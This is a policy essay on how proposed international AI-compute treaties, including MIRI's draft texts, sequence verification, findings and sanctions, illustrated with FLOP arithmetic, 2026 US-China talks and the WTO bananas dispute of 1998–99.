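# Verification before sanctions in international agreements on AI compute and training runs

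## Why the order of checking and punishing matters in an agreement on AI compute

An agreement on AI compute would be a treaty in which states limit the computing work that goes into AI systems. "Compute" covers both the chips and the work they do. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and advocacy groups have published drafts, and governments have held talks on related subjects. Under the general scheme, which resembles arms control, states would declare their large computing sites, inspectors or instruments would check them, and a state that broke the rules would face a penalty.

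The agreement needs a procedure between the check and the penalty. Somebody must decide that a breach occurred, and the other states must know the first and last days on which they may respond. If the negotiators get the order or the deadlines wrong, the agreement can fail even when the inspectors do their work well.

### What the agreement would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides agreements on AI compute into three components: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. It covers the technical mechanisms and sets aside legal and sovereignty frictions. The order of checking and punishing is a matter for the institution, but it depends heavily on what the technical mechanisms can do and how fast.

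The rules can rest on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a state must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training an AI model consists of a very large number of such operations, so their total measures the size of the run. An inspector can estimate that total from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

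An inspector can also estimate the computation used in training from the model itself. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. If the hardware could have done far more work than the declared model needed, the inspector has a reason to ask what else ran there.

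An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. At 40% of that peak, a site with 10,000 of these chips performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days and 3 × 10²⁵ in 90. A site of this size draws roughly 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can't reliably detect data centres below about that level.

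Negotiators can also state the threshold as a speed, in FLOP per second, which limits equipment that inspectors can count in a visit. If the limit is on total FLOP, inspectors have to check a run that extends over weeks, and those who arrive late may have only records to examine.

Suspicions would be common under either rule. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. It identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the chips. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so an inspectorate with access to declarations should do better. Still, states would probably enter an agreement with many chips unaccounted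 for, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

### From suspicion to sanction

Four terms recur in any account of what happens next.

- Verification is the gathering and testing of evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations.
- A finding is a decision, by whoever the agreement empowers, that a party has or has not complied.
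- An entitlement is the right of an injured state to impose a sanction once stated conditions are met.
- A sanction is a cost imposed in answer to a breach. It may consist in suspending one's own obligations, which lawyers call retaliation.

An agreement has to distinguish between evidence, a finding of breach, the right to impose sanctions, and the decision to use that right, though everyday speech blurs them. If inspectors report 10,000 chips under heavy load in an undeclared hall, someone still has to decide whether that evidence amounts to a breach. A state with the right to impose sanctions may also choose not to, for instance because the threat alone persuades the other side to negotiate.

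The full sequence runs as follows:

suspicion → clarification → inspection → finding → time to correct → compliance review → sanction → lifting

Suppose State A notices an unexplained power draw at a warehouse in State B. A asks B for an explanation and, if the answer does not satisfy it, requests a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such inspections. After the inspectors report, the deciding body determines whether B is in breach. If it is, B gets some time to correct the breach by shutting the site down or placing it under monitoring. If A and B then disagree about whether B has done so, a second proceeding, the compliance review, settles the dispute. A becomes entitled to impose its sanction only if B is still in breach, and the sanction ends when B complies.

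An actual agreement could merge or drop some of these steps, and the published drafts differ on this. "Sequencing" is the usual name for the order the parties choose and the deadlines for moving from one step to the next.

### One deadline and two failures

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed to carry out no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their treaty lets an injured state suspend its own obligations, but only within 30 days of filing a complaint. On 1 March, A files a complaint about the warehouse from the earlier example, which holds 10,000 chips. The inspection and the finding together take 90 days, so A's right to suspend expires before the finding is made.

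A must decide by 31 March whether to suspend its obligations, but the finding on whether B has cheated is not due until 30 May. If A suspends them and the finding clears B, A will have broken the treaty. If A waits and the finding confirms its complaint, its right to respond will have lapsed 60 days earlier. The choice is harder if B started training on the day of the complaint, because the run will have only just reached the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP when A's deadline expires, leaving barely a breach to find. By 30 May the run will have reached three times the limit.

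Both governments can foresee this. B needs to hold out for a month, so A may learn to suspend its obligations on day 29 of every dispute as a precaution. Every complaint would then lead to a sanction, whatever the facts. The World Trade Organization's rules contain a similar conflict between a 30-day deadline and a 90-day review.

To fix this, A and B amend their treaty to bar any sanction before a finding, but they set no time limit on the check. B then objects to one of the inspectors, disputes which halls belong to the site, asks for time to move a company's trade secrets out of view, and requests a second round of measurements. By day 300 there is still no report, so A has not yet gained the right to impose sanctions. The training run, if there is one, has reached about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

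Even a fully compliant state would want to protect its companies' designs and keep a hostile inspector out, so B's objections may be sincere, and A cannot treat delay as proof of guilt. This makes the second failure hard to write rules against.

The two repairs conflict, because a rule that sanctions must wait for the finding rewards whoever can delay it, while a fixed date for sanctions brings back the choice A faced on 31 March. An agreement therefore needs further provisions, such as a cap on the length of the check and a default rule for what happens if the deciding body does not decide in time. It can also provide for a temporary, reversible measure, such as pausing the suspected cluster during the check. Each of these provisions shifts the risk of error from one state to the other, and how much risk either state will accept depends on how much harm the errors would do.

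### What each error costs

If A punishes B when B has complied, the sanction is unjust and may also leave B with little reason to stay in the agreement. A might suspend its own limits and start training above the threshold. B, having kept its promise, would then see its rival pull ahead because of a false accusation. If A waits while B cheats, however, B may gain a lead that no later sanction can reverse. The response window is the time A has to respond to a secret advance before it is too late. Even an accurate finding is of little use to A if it arrives after that window has closed.

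Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the same dilemma for Washington and Beijing. If American laboratories slow down and China does not, Washington could sacrifice its strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers while believing that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has every reason to defect. She argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". She offers no measurements, but her argument helps explain why the sequence matters. A state can detect cheating and have a heavy sanction ready, yet still deter nobody if the procedure delays the sanction until a year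 after detection.

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off plainer. Let p be the probability, on A's evidence, that B is cheating. Let F be the cost of sanctioning a compliant B, and W the cost of waiting while a cheating B carries on. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

p × W > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + W)

A party that suspects another of cheating can err by imposing a false sanction or by waiting while the cheating continues. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should act once it thinks cheating is more likely than not. That threshold falls to 10% if waiting is nine times as harmful as a false sanction, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. Nobody has measured either harm for an AI agreement, and much of the disagreement about sequencing comes from different estimates of them. People who fear a sudden, decisive lead will rate the harm of waiting very high,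 while people who fear that the agreement will collapse will say the same of a false sanction.

Verification changes p, A's estimate of the probability of cheating. Before an inspection, A may think cheating is 30% likely, and afterwards 95% or 2%. A 30-day deadline forces A to decide while p is still 30%. A check that never ends also leaves p unchanged, while W keeps rising because the training run keeps growing. The formula also assumes that A reports its suspicion honestly. A government that wants to leave the agreement anyway can overstate p, which is the main reason to have someone other than the accuser decide whether cheating occurred.

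### The state of diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are a long way from negotiating any of this. The most relevant talks are between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two countries agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese release says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits (Global Times, 2026, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*). China's commerce ministry says a first dialogue took place during the September trade talks, which would make the November meeting the second (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

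It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. The two sides agreed to hold it on the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, still described it as due that month.

The public accounts of these talks do not mention enforcement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The White House announcement of the incident channel gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Experts who spoke to the broadcaster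 VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, pointed out that even notification would require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents first.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is an obligation of sorts, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither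 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore lacks the first step in the sequence, which is a way to check whether the promise is kept.

Trump's position is unclear. VOA reported that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. Scholars have gone further than officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals could become concrete claims that the two countries can check through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. It adds that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

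Washington already restricts China's access to compute without any treaty procedure. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States needed no finding of breach, and there is no agreed condition for ending the restrictions. Washington would have to give up this freedom under a treaty that made such measures wait for an inspection report.

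## How published drafts of AI agreements order the steps

The most detailed drafts of an agreement on AI compute come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Both define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

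The two texts share fifteen articles and much of their wording. They differ mainly in who runs the agreement. The book's treaty creates a global agency, while Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has negotiated either text. The book's drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and both texts present their numbers as guesses. Both set out most of the steps from suspicion to sanction, and small choices in the wording affect whether a complaint can lead to a result.

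### Training limits and a presumption about intent

Article IV of both drafts bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers need no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts and hand over the training code and an estimate of the total computation.

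Scher and colleagues set these limits low, with the ban slightly below the scale of the leading models of August 2025, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. They expect models at this scale to be safe with current algorithms, so a training run would breach the agreement well before it was large enough to cause a catastrophe.

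The drafts differ on what happens when the supervisors do not respond to a report. Under Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the agency's failure to respond within 30 days counts as approval. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the state can appeal against excessive delay. In the coalition draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so the run cannot start if they do not respond.

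Supervisors can also pause a declared run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities, and the pause lasts until they consider the run safe. They don't need to find a breach first. This power is weaker in the coalition draft, where the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could block an order to pause a run on its own territory, though it could also prevent a run from starting on the other's.

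Under Article II of both drafts, the parties must presume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the limits in Article IV without authorisation. An accuser then needs to show only the scale of the training and the lack of permission. A company that trained an oversized medical model without first obtaining one of the exemptions in Article IV would fall under this presumption, and Article II gives its government no procedure for rebutting it.

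The presumption also covers projects that are not dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the agreement, a new unauthorised run of that size would count as an attempt at superintelligence. The drafters accept this breadth because they consider a limit set too high far more dangerous than one set too low.

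Other breaches are easier to establish. Article V requires states to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a declared, monitored facility. The warehouse in the earlier example holds 10,000 undeclared chips, which is 625 times that limit. Inspectors could confirm this breach by counting the chips, regardless of what they are used for. To invoke the presumption as well, the accuser would need evidence of training.

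### From a complaint to a finding

A state starts a dispute under Article XI by notifying the accused state, the head of the supervising body and the Executive Council, which is the political organ in both drafts. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The drafters borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days. According to the annotation in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they chose five because digital developments spread so quickly, and even five may be too many.

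If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to adjudicate and request a challenge inspection under Article X. The Council may seek more information, approve the inspection or drop the case. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which makes it harder to remove evidence.

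The accused state keeps some control over the inspection. Both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the supervising body keeps lists of approved names so that the states don't have to start from scratch each time. Neither draft covers the case where a state rejects every proposed inspector. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

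The Council then decides whether a breach occurred. If it finds one, it may choose to require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which can include sabotage and military strikes.

| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint | Accused state | 36 hours |
| Clarify the matter | Accused state | 5 days |
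| Decide on a challenge inspection | Executive Council | None |
| Open the site | Accused state | 24 hours after the Council's call |
| Inspect and report | Inspectors | None |
| Decide whether a breach occurred | Executive Council | None |
| Choose the measures | Executive Council | None |

All the deadlines fall on the accused state, with one possible exception. Article III of the If Anyone Builds It treaty has the Council vote on matters of substance if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, which would stop members from blocking a decision by prolonging debate. However, the clause refers to accepting "changes" and appears among the rules on technical definitions, so it may not apply to findings. It also does not limit how long the Council may spend gathering evidence beforehand.

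The drafters quote as their model a passage of the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets that treaty's council recommend a time limit for any procedure the parties agree on. They did not include this power in Article XI of their draft. They also left out two later steps, the time to correct a breach and the compliance review. The draft's Council could presumably improvise both, but an accused state would have no right to either.

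The missing deadlines matter because the hardware is fast. At 40% of their peak, the 10,000 chips in the warehouse perform 10²⁴ operations in about 69 hours. A run that began on the day of the complaint would exceed the limit two days before the accused state had to explain itself. A site with 1,000 chips would take 29 days, which leaves time for an inspection if the Council approves one within a week or two. Because the limit includes a safety margin, stopping a run somewhat past it would still be worthwhile, but neither text requires the Council to decide by then.

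### Whether the accused can block a finding

In the book's treaty, the Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, and ten other states are elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the Council, or eight votes, and a finding also needs a majority. A Council member accused of cheating could vote in its own case but could not block the decision alone.

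A great power would need fewer allies to block a decision if they stayed away from the meeting. The quorum is two-thirds of the Council, or ten members, so six absences would prevent a vote. A great power with five reliable allies could do this, although their absence would be conspicuous.

The Executive Council in the coalition draft starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. Article III requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions". If the members can't agree, the proposal fails. Article X repeats the consensus requirement for challenge inspections, and neither article bars a member from voting on a complaint against itself. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

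The rule is less clear for findings, because the draft doesn't define "proactive". A decision that a state has broken the agreement and must surrender its chips seems to qualify, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as governing by unanimous consensus. On this reading, either founding member can block a finding against itself. If a finding is not a proactive decision, the draft has no voting rule for it, and the two members would first have to decide how to vote on it, presumably also by consensus.

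MIRI suggests that the Council could act as a "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible when the accused is a third country, which has no vote on the Council, although the United States or China could still shield a friendly country. In a dispute between the United States and China, the Council's only two voting members would be the accuser and the accused.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because, they argue, control of the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, a small council can adapt the rules faster, and powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They also expect each of the two countries to trust its own intelligence services more than any international body. Article X therefore has both countries run independent verification efforts and requires the technical body to give them everything it receives, unfiltered.

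The 15-member council can reach a finding against a great power, which may deter great powers from joining. The two-member council is easier for them to accept because it cannot find against them without their consent. Under the coalition draft, Washington could have good evidence that Beijing was cheating, share all of it with the Council, and still be unable to obtain a finding.

### Acting without a finding

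Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It treaty also lets a state take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The coalition draft has nearly identical wording. The actions can include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the target may be a party to the agreement or a state that never joined.

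The Council does not have to find a breach before a state acts. The article assigns no one to judge whether the evidence is credible, so in practice the acting state decides. The presumption in Article II helps that state, because if it has evidence of a large unauthorised run, it does not need separate evidence of the forbidden aim.

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, a state should first try other approaches, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The list is open-ended, but it mentions neither a complaint under Article XI nor a challenge inspection, so a state could try everything on it without asking anyone to check the facts.

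A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, names the targeted activities and assets, and sets out the conditions under which the state will stop. It can delay the statement for as long as security requires. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted, it can impose the same measures as for any other breach. Other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions.

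The review has no deadline either. In the book's treaty, a majority of the Council can condemn the acting state, and the Council reports to the conference of all parties. In the coalition draft, the consensus rule appears to apply again, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The country it struck would then have no authoritative ruling to rely on, and any response might look like a forbidden reprisal.

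Scher and colleagues defend Article XII on grounds of speed and deterrence. They set the deadlines in Article XI in hours and days, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before they act, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They would rather state the power to act explicitly than leave it implicit, partly so that a government tempted to cheat knows what to expect, and partly because a written power can carry conditions. They think force should come only after diplomacy has failed. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but they add that a precedent for a measure shows it is feasible and does not show it is effective.

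### Do Protective Actions defeat the council procedure?

Article XII applies only to activities aimed at superintelligence, so it does not cover many disputes. A late inventory of chips or the mistreatment of a whistleblower, for example, would have to go through Article XI, where the five-day exchange might clear up an honest mistake. Article I also commits the parties to dispute resolution to keep unnecessary Protective Actions to a minimum.

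The requirement of necessity also gives the council procedure some weight in serious cases. If inspectors could be inside the warehouse tomorrow, State A would struggle to show that it needed to bomb it today. The threat of Article XII also gives State B a strong reason to cooperate under Article XI and let the inspectors in.

This reading depends on an inspection being available, and the two councils differ on that. Under the book's treaty, eight votes are enough for an inspection, whoever the accused is. Under the coalition draft, an accused founding member can refuse, and the accuser can then credibly argue that nothing short of a Protective Action will work. Between the United States and China, Article XI guarantees little more than an explanation within five days. After that, any enforcement would have to come from outside the Council, through ordinary pressure from rival states or through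 Article XII.

The exception for time-sensitive situations widens the gap. If 10,000 chips can cross the limit in three days, a government could describe almost any suspicion about a large site as urgent. The evidence may also be ambiguous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

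How worrying this is depends on the two errors weighed earlier, waiting while a rival cheats and punishing a rival that has complied. MIRI's researchers believe that waiting could kill everyone, so they accept modest evidence. Someone who doubts that one run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP could do such harm will want the facts checked first. The severity of the sanction also matters, because a mistaken airstrike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, whereas a mistaken tariff can be repaid. Even if MIRI is right about the danger, the risk of war is a reason to want an inspection before a strike, and the drafts could have required one whenever the accused state grants access within 24 hours.

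### Other proposals

An earlier draft omits much of this procedure. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presented a text written with Akash Wasil that also bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and starts regulating them at 10²¹. Article XII requires states in a dispute to consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It sets no deadline, names no body to decide the dispute, and provides for no finding or sanction.

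Miotti's draft leaves verification equally unfinished. The parties would declare their large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate a protocol for independent investigations and an agency to enforce the treaty. They would report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council. The strongest provision is a domestic one, under which each state must regularly test its ability to halt a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the limit. That would help a government willing to stop its own companies, but Miotti leaves later negotiations to decide how to deal with a government that is itself cheating. A text this short may be easier to sign, but an injured state would have to seek remedies outside the treaty.

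Some newer proposals would build the sanction into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, suggests revoking the digital licences that chips would need in order to run, making chips deactivate themselves at a FLOP cap, and restricting trade with violators. Deactivation at the cap would not require a council's decision, but someone would have to decide that a licence holder deserves revocation, so an agreement would still need to specify who decides and by when.

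Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include licences of this type. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools such as on-chip metering and hardware-enabled enforcement, which do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that this literature describes two kinds of enforcement. In one, violations might lead to sanctions or to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. In the other, states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop the computing by withholding its key. The keys would reverse the usual order, because a state could stop the computing first and argue about the facts afterwards. They would also let a state halt a compliant rival. Finke hopes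 such infrastructure will exist but assumes it won't. Without it, he expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Drafts also differ on how easily a suspected state can leave. MIRI's texts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the fastest construction time on record for a frontier data centre, so that signatories can respond if an outsider begins to catch up. An accused state could therefore leave before a slow council reached its finding. Finke leaves open how the other signatories should treat a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

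Research on verification tends not to cover the steps that follow an inspector's report. Koopmanschap and Barten selected their eight proposals for concrete technical measures and left out work on institutional design. A negotiator can use their comparison to see which drafts include cameras, inspectors or chip registries, but it was not meant to show how long a council may take to consider an inspector's report or what an injured state may do in the meantime.

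## How two deadlines collided at the World Trade Organization

MIRI's drafts set no deadline for the council that decides whether a state has cheated. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the opposite problem, because its rules set a deadline for nearly every step of a dispute and two of those deadlines conflict. A member that wants to retaliate is sure of getting permission only within a 30-day window, but the review of whether it has grounds to retaliate takes 90 days. The conflict became acute in a dispute over banana imports in 1998 and 1999, which WTO documents record almost day by day.

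This dispute began at a later stage than the warehouse example. A WTO panel had already found a breach, and the losing side had changed its rules in the time it was given. The parties disagreed about whether the change was good enough, a question decided in a compliance review.

### The steps after a finding

The Dispute Settlement Understanding, part of the treaty package that created the WTO, sets out the procedure. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, publishes the full text. A member that believes another has broken a trade agreement takes the case to a panel, usually of three people, which writes a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which includes all members, then adopts the report.

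Under Article 21.3, a member that loses a dispute and cannot comply at once gets a "reasonable period of time" to do so. It can propose a period for the DSB to approve, or agree on one with the complainant within 45 days. Otherwise, an arbitrator sets the period, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months.

The two sides may then disagree about whether the loser has complied. Article 21.5 requires them to settle that disagreement through "these dispute settlement procedures", before the original panel if possible. The panel has 90 days to report but may take longer if it explains why.

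Article 22 deals with retaliation, which the Understanding calls the suspension of concessions. It usually means higher tariffs on the loser's goods. By the end of the reasonable period, a loser that has not complied must open talks on compensation if the complainant asks for them. If the talks produce no agreement within 20 days after the period ends, Article 22.2 lets the complainant ask the DSB for permission to retaliate. Under Article 22.6, the DSB has to grant permission within 30 days of the end of the period. The amount of retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser objects to the proposed amount, arbitrators settle it within 60 days of the end of the period, and the complainant may not retaliate during the arbitration.

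Article 23 bars members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules, and from retaliating without the DSB's permission.

The table puts these deadlines on one timeline. Day 0 is the end of the reasonable period, which was 1 January 1999 in the bananas dispute.

| Day | What the Understanding provides | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reasonable period ends | 1 January 1999 |
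| 20 | Without a deal on compensation, the complainant may ask to retaliate (Article 22.2) | 21 January |
| 30 | Last day for near-automatic permission (Article 22.6) | 31 January |
| 60 | Arbitrators' decision on the amount is due (Article 22.6) | 2 March |
| 90 | Compliance report is due, if the review began on day 0 (Article 21.5) | 1 April |
| 180 | Latest end of an appeal, if a party appealed on day 90 (Article 17.5) | 30 June |

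The deadlines in Article 22 all run from day 0, but the 90 days for the compliance review run from the day the dispute goes to the panel. A review that starts on day 0 therefore ends 60 days after the window for permission has closed and 30 days after the arbitrators should have fixed the amount of retaliation. The arbitrators would have to measure the harm before the panel had ruled on whether there was any.

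To finish by day 30, the review would have to begin 60 days before the reasonable period ends. The complainant cannot count on starting that early, because the loser may use the whole period and announce its new rules on the last day. Even if the report is on time, Article 16 gives members at least 20 days to consider it before the DSB may adopt it, and an appeal can take up to 90 days more.

### What a complainant loses on day 30

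The DSB normally decides by consensus, which exists when no member present at the meeting formally objects. If this rule applied to retaliation, the losing state could block any request by objecting.

Article 22.6 therefore reverses the rule, so the DSB must grant permission unless it decides by consensus to reject the request. A single objection blocks a rejection, and the member that made the request can object itself. Trade lawyers call this reverse consensus. In practice, a complainant that asks in time and attends the meeting gets permission. The same rule makes the adoption of panel and Appellate Body reports nearly automatic.

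However, Article 22.6 ties this guarantee to the first 30 days, and the Understanding contains no rule for a complainant that waits for a compliance review and asks on day 100 for permission to retaliate. If ordinary consensus then applies again, the state the complainant wants to punish can block the request. The complainant would be in the same position as an accuser under MIRI's coalition draft, where the United States or China can veto a finding against itself.

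A complainant that files its request in time has some protection. If the loser objects to the amount, the case goes to arbitration, and Article 22.7 requires the DSB to authorise whatever the arbitrators allow, again by reverse consensus. Article 22.7 sets no deadline for that authorisation. A cautious complainant will therefore file within the window, before anyone has checked whether the loser has complied, and rely on the arbitration to preserve its claim. The United States did this in January 1999.

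### The European Communities change their banana rules

Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought a complaint against the European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then known at the WTO, over its rules for importing bananas. According to *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*, a case history from the American trade office, USTR, the DSB set up a panel on 8 May 1996, and the panel's report reached the members on 22 May 1997. The interval was more than twelve months, although the Understanding caps it at nine. The panel found that the import regime and its licensing procedures broke trade rules.

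After an appeal, the DSB adopted the reports on 25 September 1997. An arbitrator gave the EC until 1 January 1999 to comply, slightly more than the 15 months in the guideline. The dates come from a later panel report, the WTO's *United States* (2000).

The EC rewrote its rules in two stages. The Council of the European Union adopted a new basic regulation on 20 July 1998, and the European Commission added the detailed rules on 28 October. Both applied from 1 January 1999. The EC said it had replaced its old categories of import licence with a single system and had capped the quantity of bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that could enter at a preferential tariff.

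The complainants did not believe that the new rules cured the breach, and they tried to have them reviewed early. On 18 August 1998 they requested consultations, while protesting that the EC's insistence on this step seemed "calculated to produce maximum delay". On 8 September they asked for a compliance panel, but the DSB did not set one up at its meeting on 22 September. The EC replied that it was following the normal procedures, which begin with consultations.

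Its position was not unreasonable, because a panel could hardly have reviewed detailed licensing rules that did not yet exist. But the delay used up the time available for a review. If a panel had received the complete rules on 28 October, its 90 days would have ended on 26 January 1999, five days before the window closed. If 60 days of consultations had come first, the 90 days would have ended on 27 March.

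By December the two sides had reversed their positions. On the 14th the EC asked for a compliance panel, and the United States refused to take part. Timing may explain this, because a review that started in the new year would end after the American deadline had passed.

In an unusual request, the EC asked the panel to rule that the new rules "must be presumed to conform" until somebody challenged them through the right procedure. It did not ask the panel to examine the rules and declare them lawful. On 18 December, Ecuador requested its own panel to decide whether the new rules complied. On 12 January 1999, the DSB sent both requests to the original panel, so the reports were due by 12 April.

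### Three proceedings before the same three people

On 14 January 1999, before any WTO body had ruled on the new banana regime, the United States asked for permission to suspend tariff concessions on $520 million of European trade. It made the request on day 13, a week before Article 22.2 would normally allow it, but the DSB did not take it up until a meeting that opened on 25 January.

On 29 January the EC objected to the amount, which sent the request to arbitration. It also claimed that it had withdrawn the unlawful measures by 1 January, so there was no longer any harm to retaliate for. The panel report dates the end of the DSB meeting to 1 February. The Appellate Body's December report in the same case, *United States* (2000), places both the American request and the EC's objection at a meeting on 2 February. The 30 days had just run out by either date.

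The DSB also gave the arbitration to the original panel, so Stuart Harbinson, Kym Anderson and Christian Häberli had to handle three proceedings about one set of rules. Their decision on the amount of retaliation was due on 2 March, and their two compliance reports almost six weeks later. The DSB chairman did not tell them which question to take first. He said that because the same people were handling all three proceedings, they would find a "logical way forward".

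On 2 March the three issued an "initial decision" that asked the parties for more information. Gorbylev and Novaković (2013), in *Retaliation under the WTO Agreement*, interpret this as how the arbitrators merged the two timetables, since it postponed the arbitration until compliance had been decided. All three results went to the parties on 6 April. The compliance reports were six days early and the arbitration was 35 days late. Article 22.6 provides that arbitrators "shall" finish within 60 days but sets no consequence if they don't.

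The arbitrators explained that they had to decide for themselves whether the EC had complied before they could calculate the permitted retaliation, even though Article 22.7 mentions only the amount and the choice of concessions. They could authorise retaliation only up to the level of the harm, and if the new regime was lawful, it caused no relevant harm and the permitted amount was zero.

The arbitrators concluded that it had not complied, and they put the harm to the United States at $191.4 million a year. The United States had been right about the breach but had claimed 2.7 times that amount. If it had acted on its own figures in January, its retaliation would have covered $328.6 million more trade each year than the arbitrators allowed.

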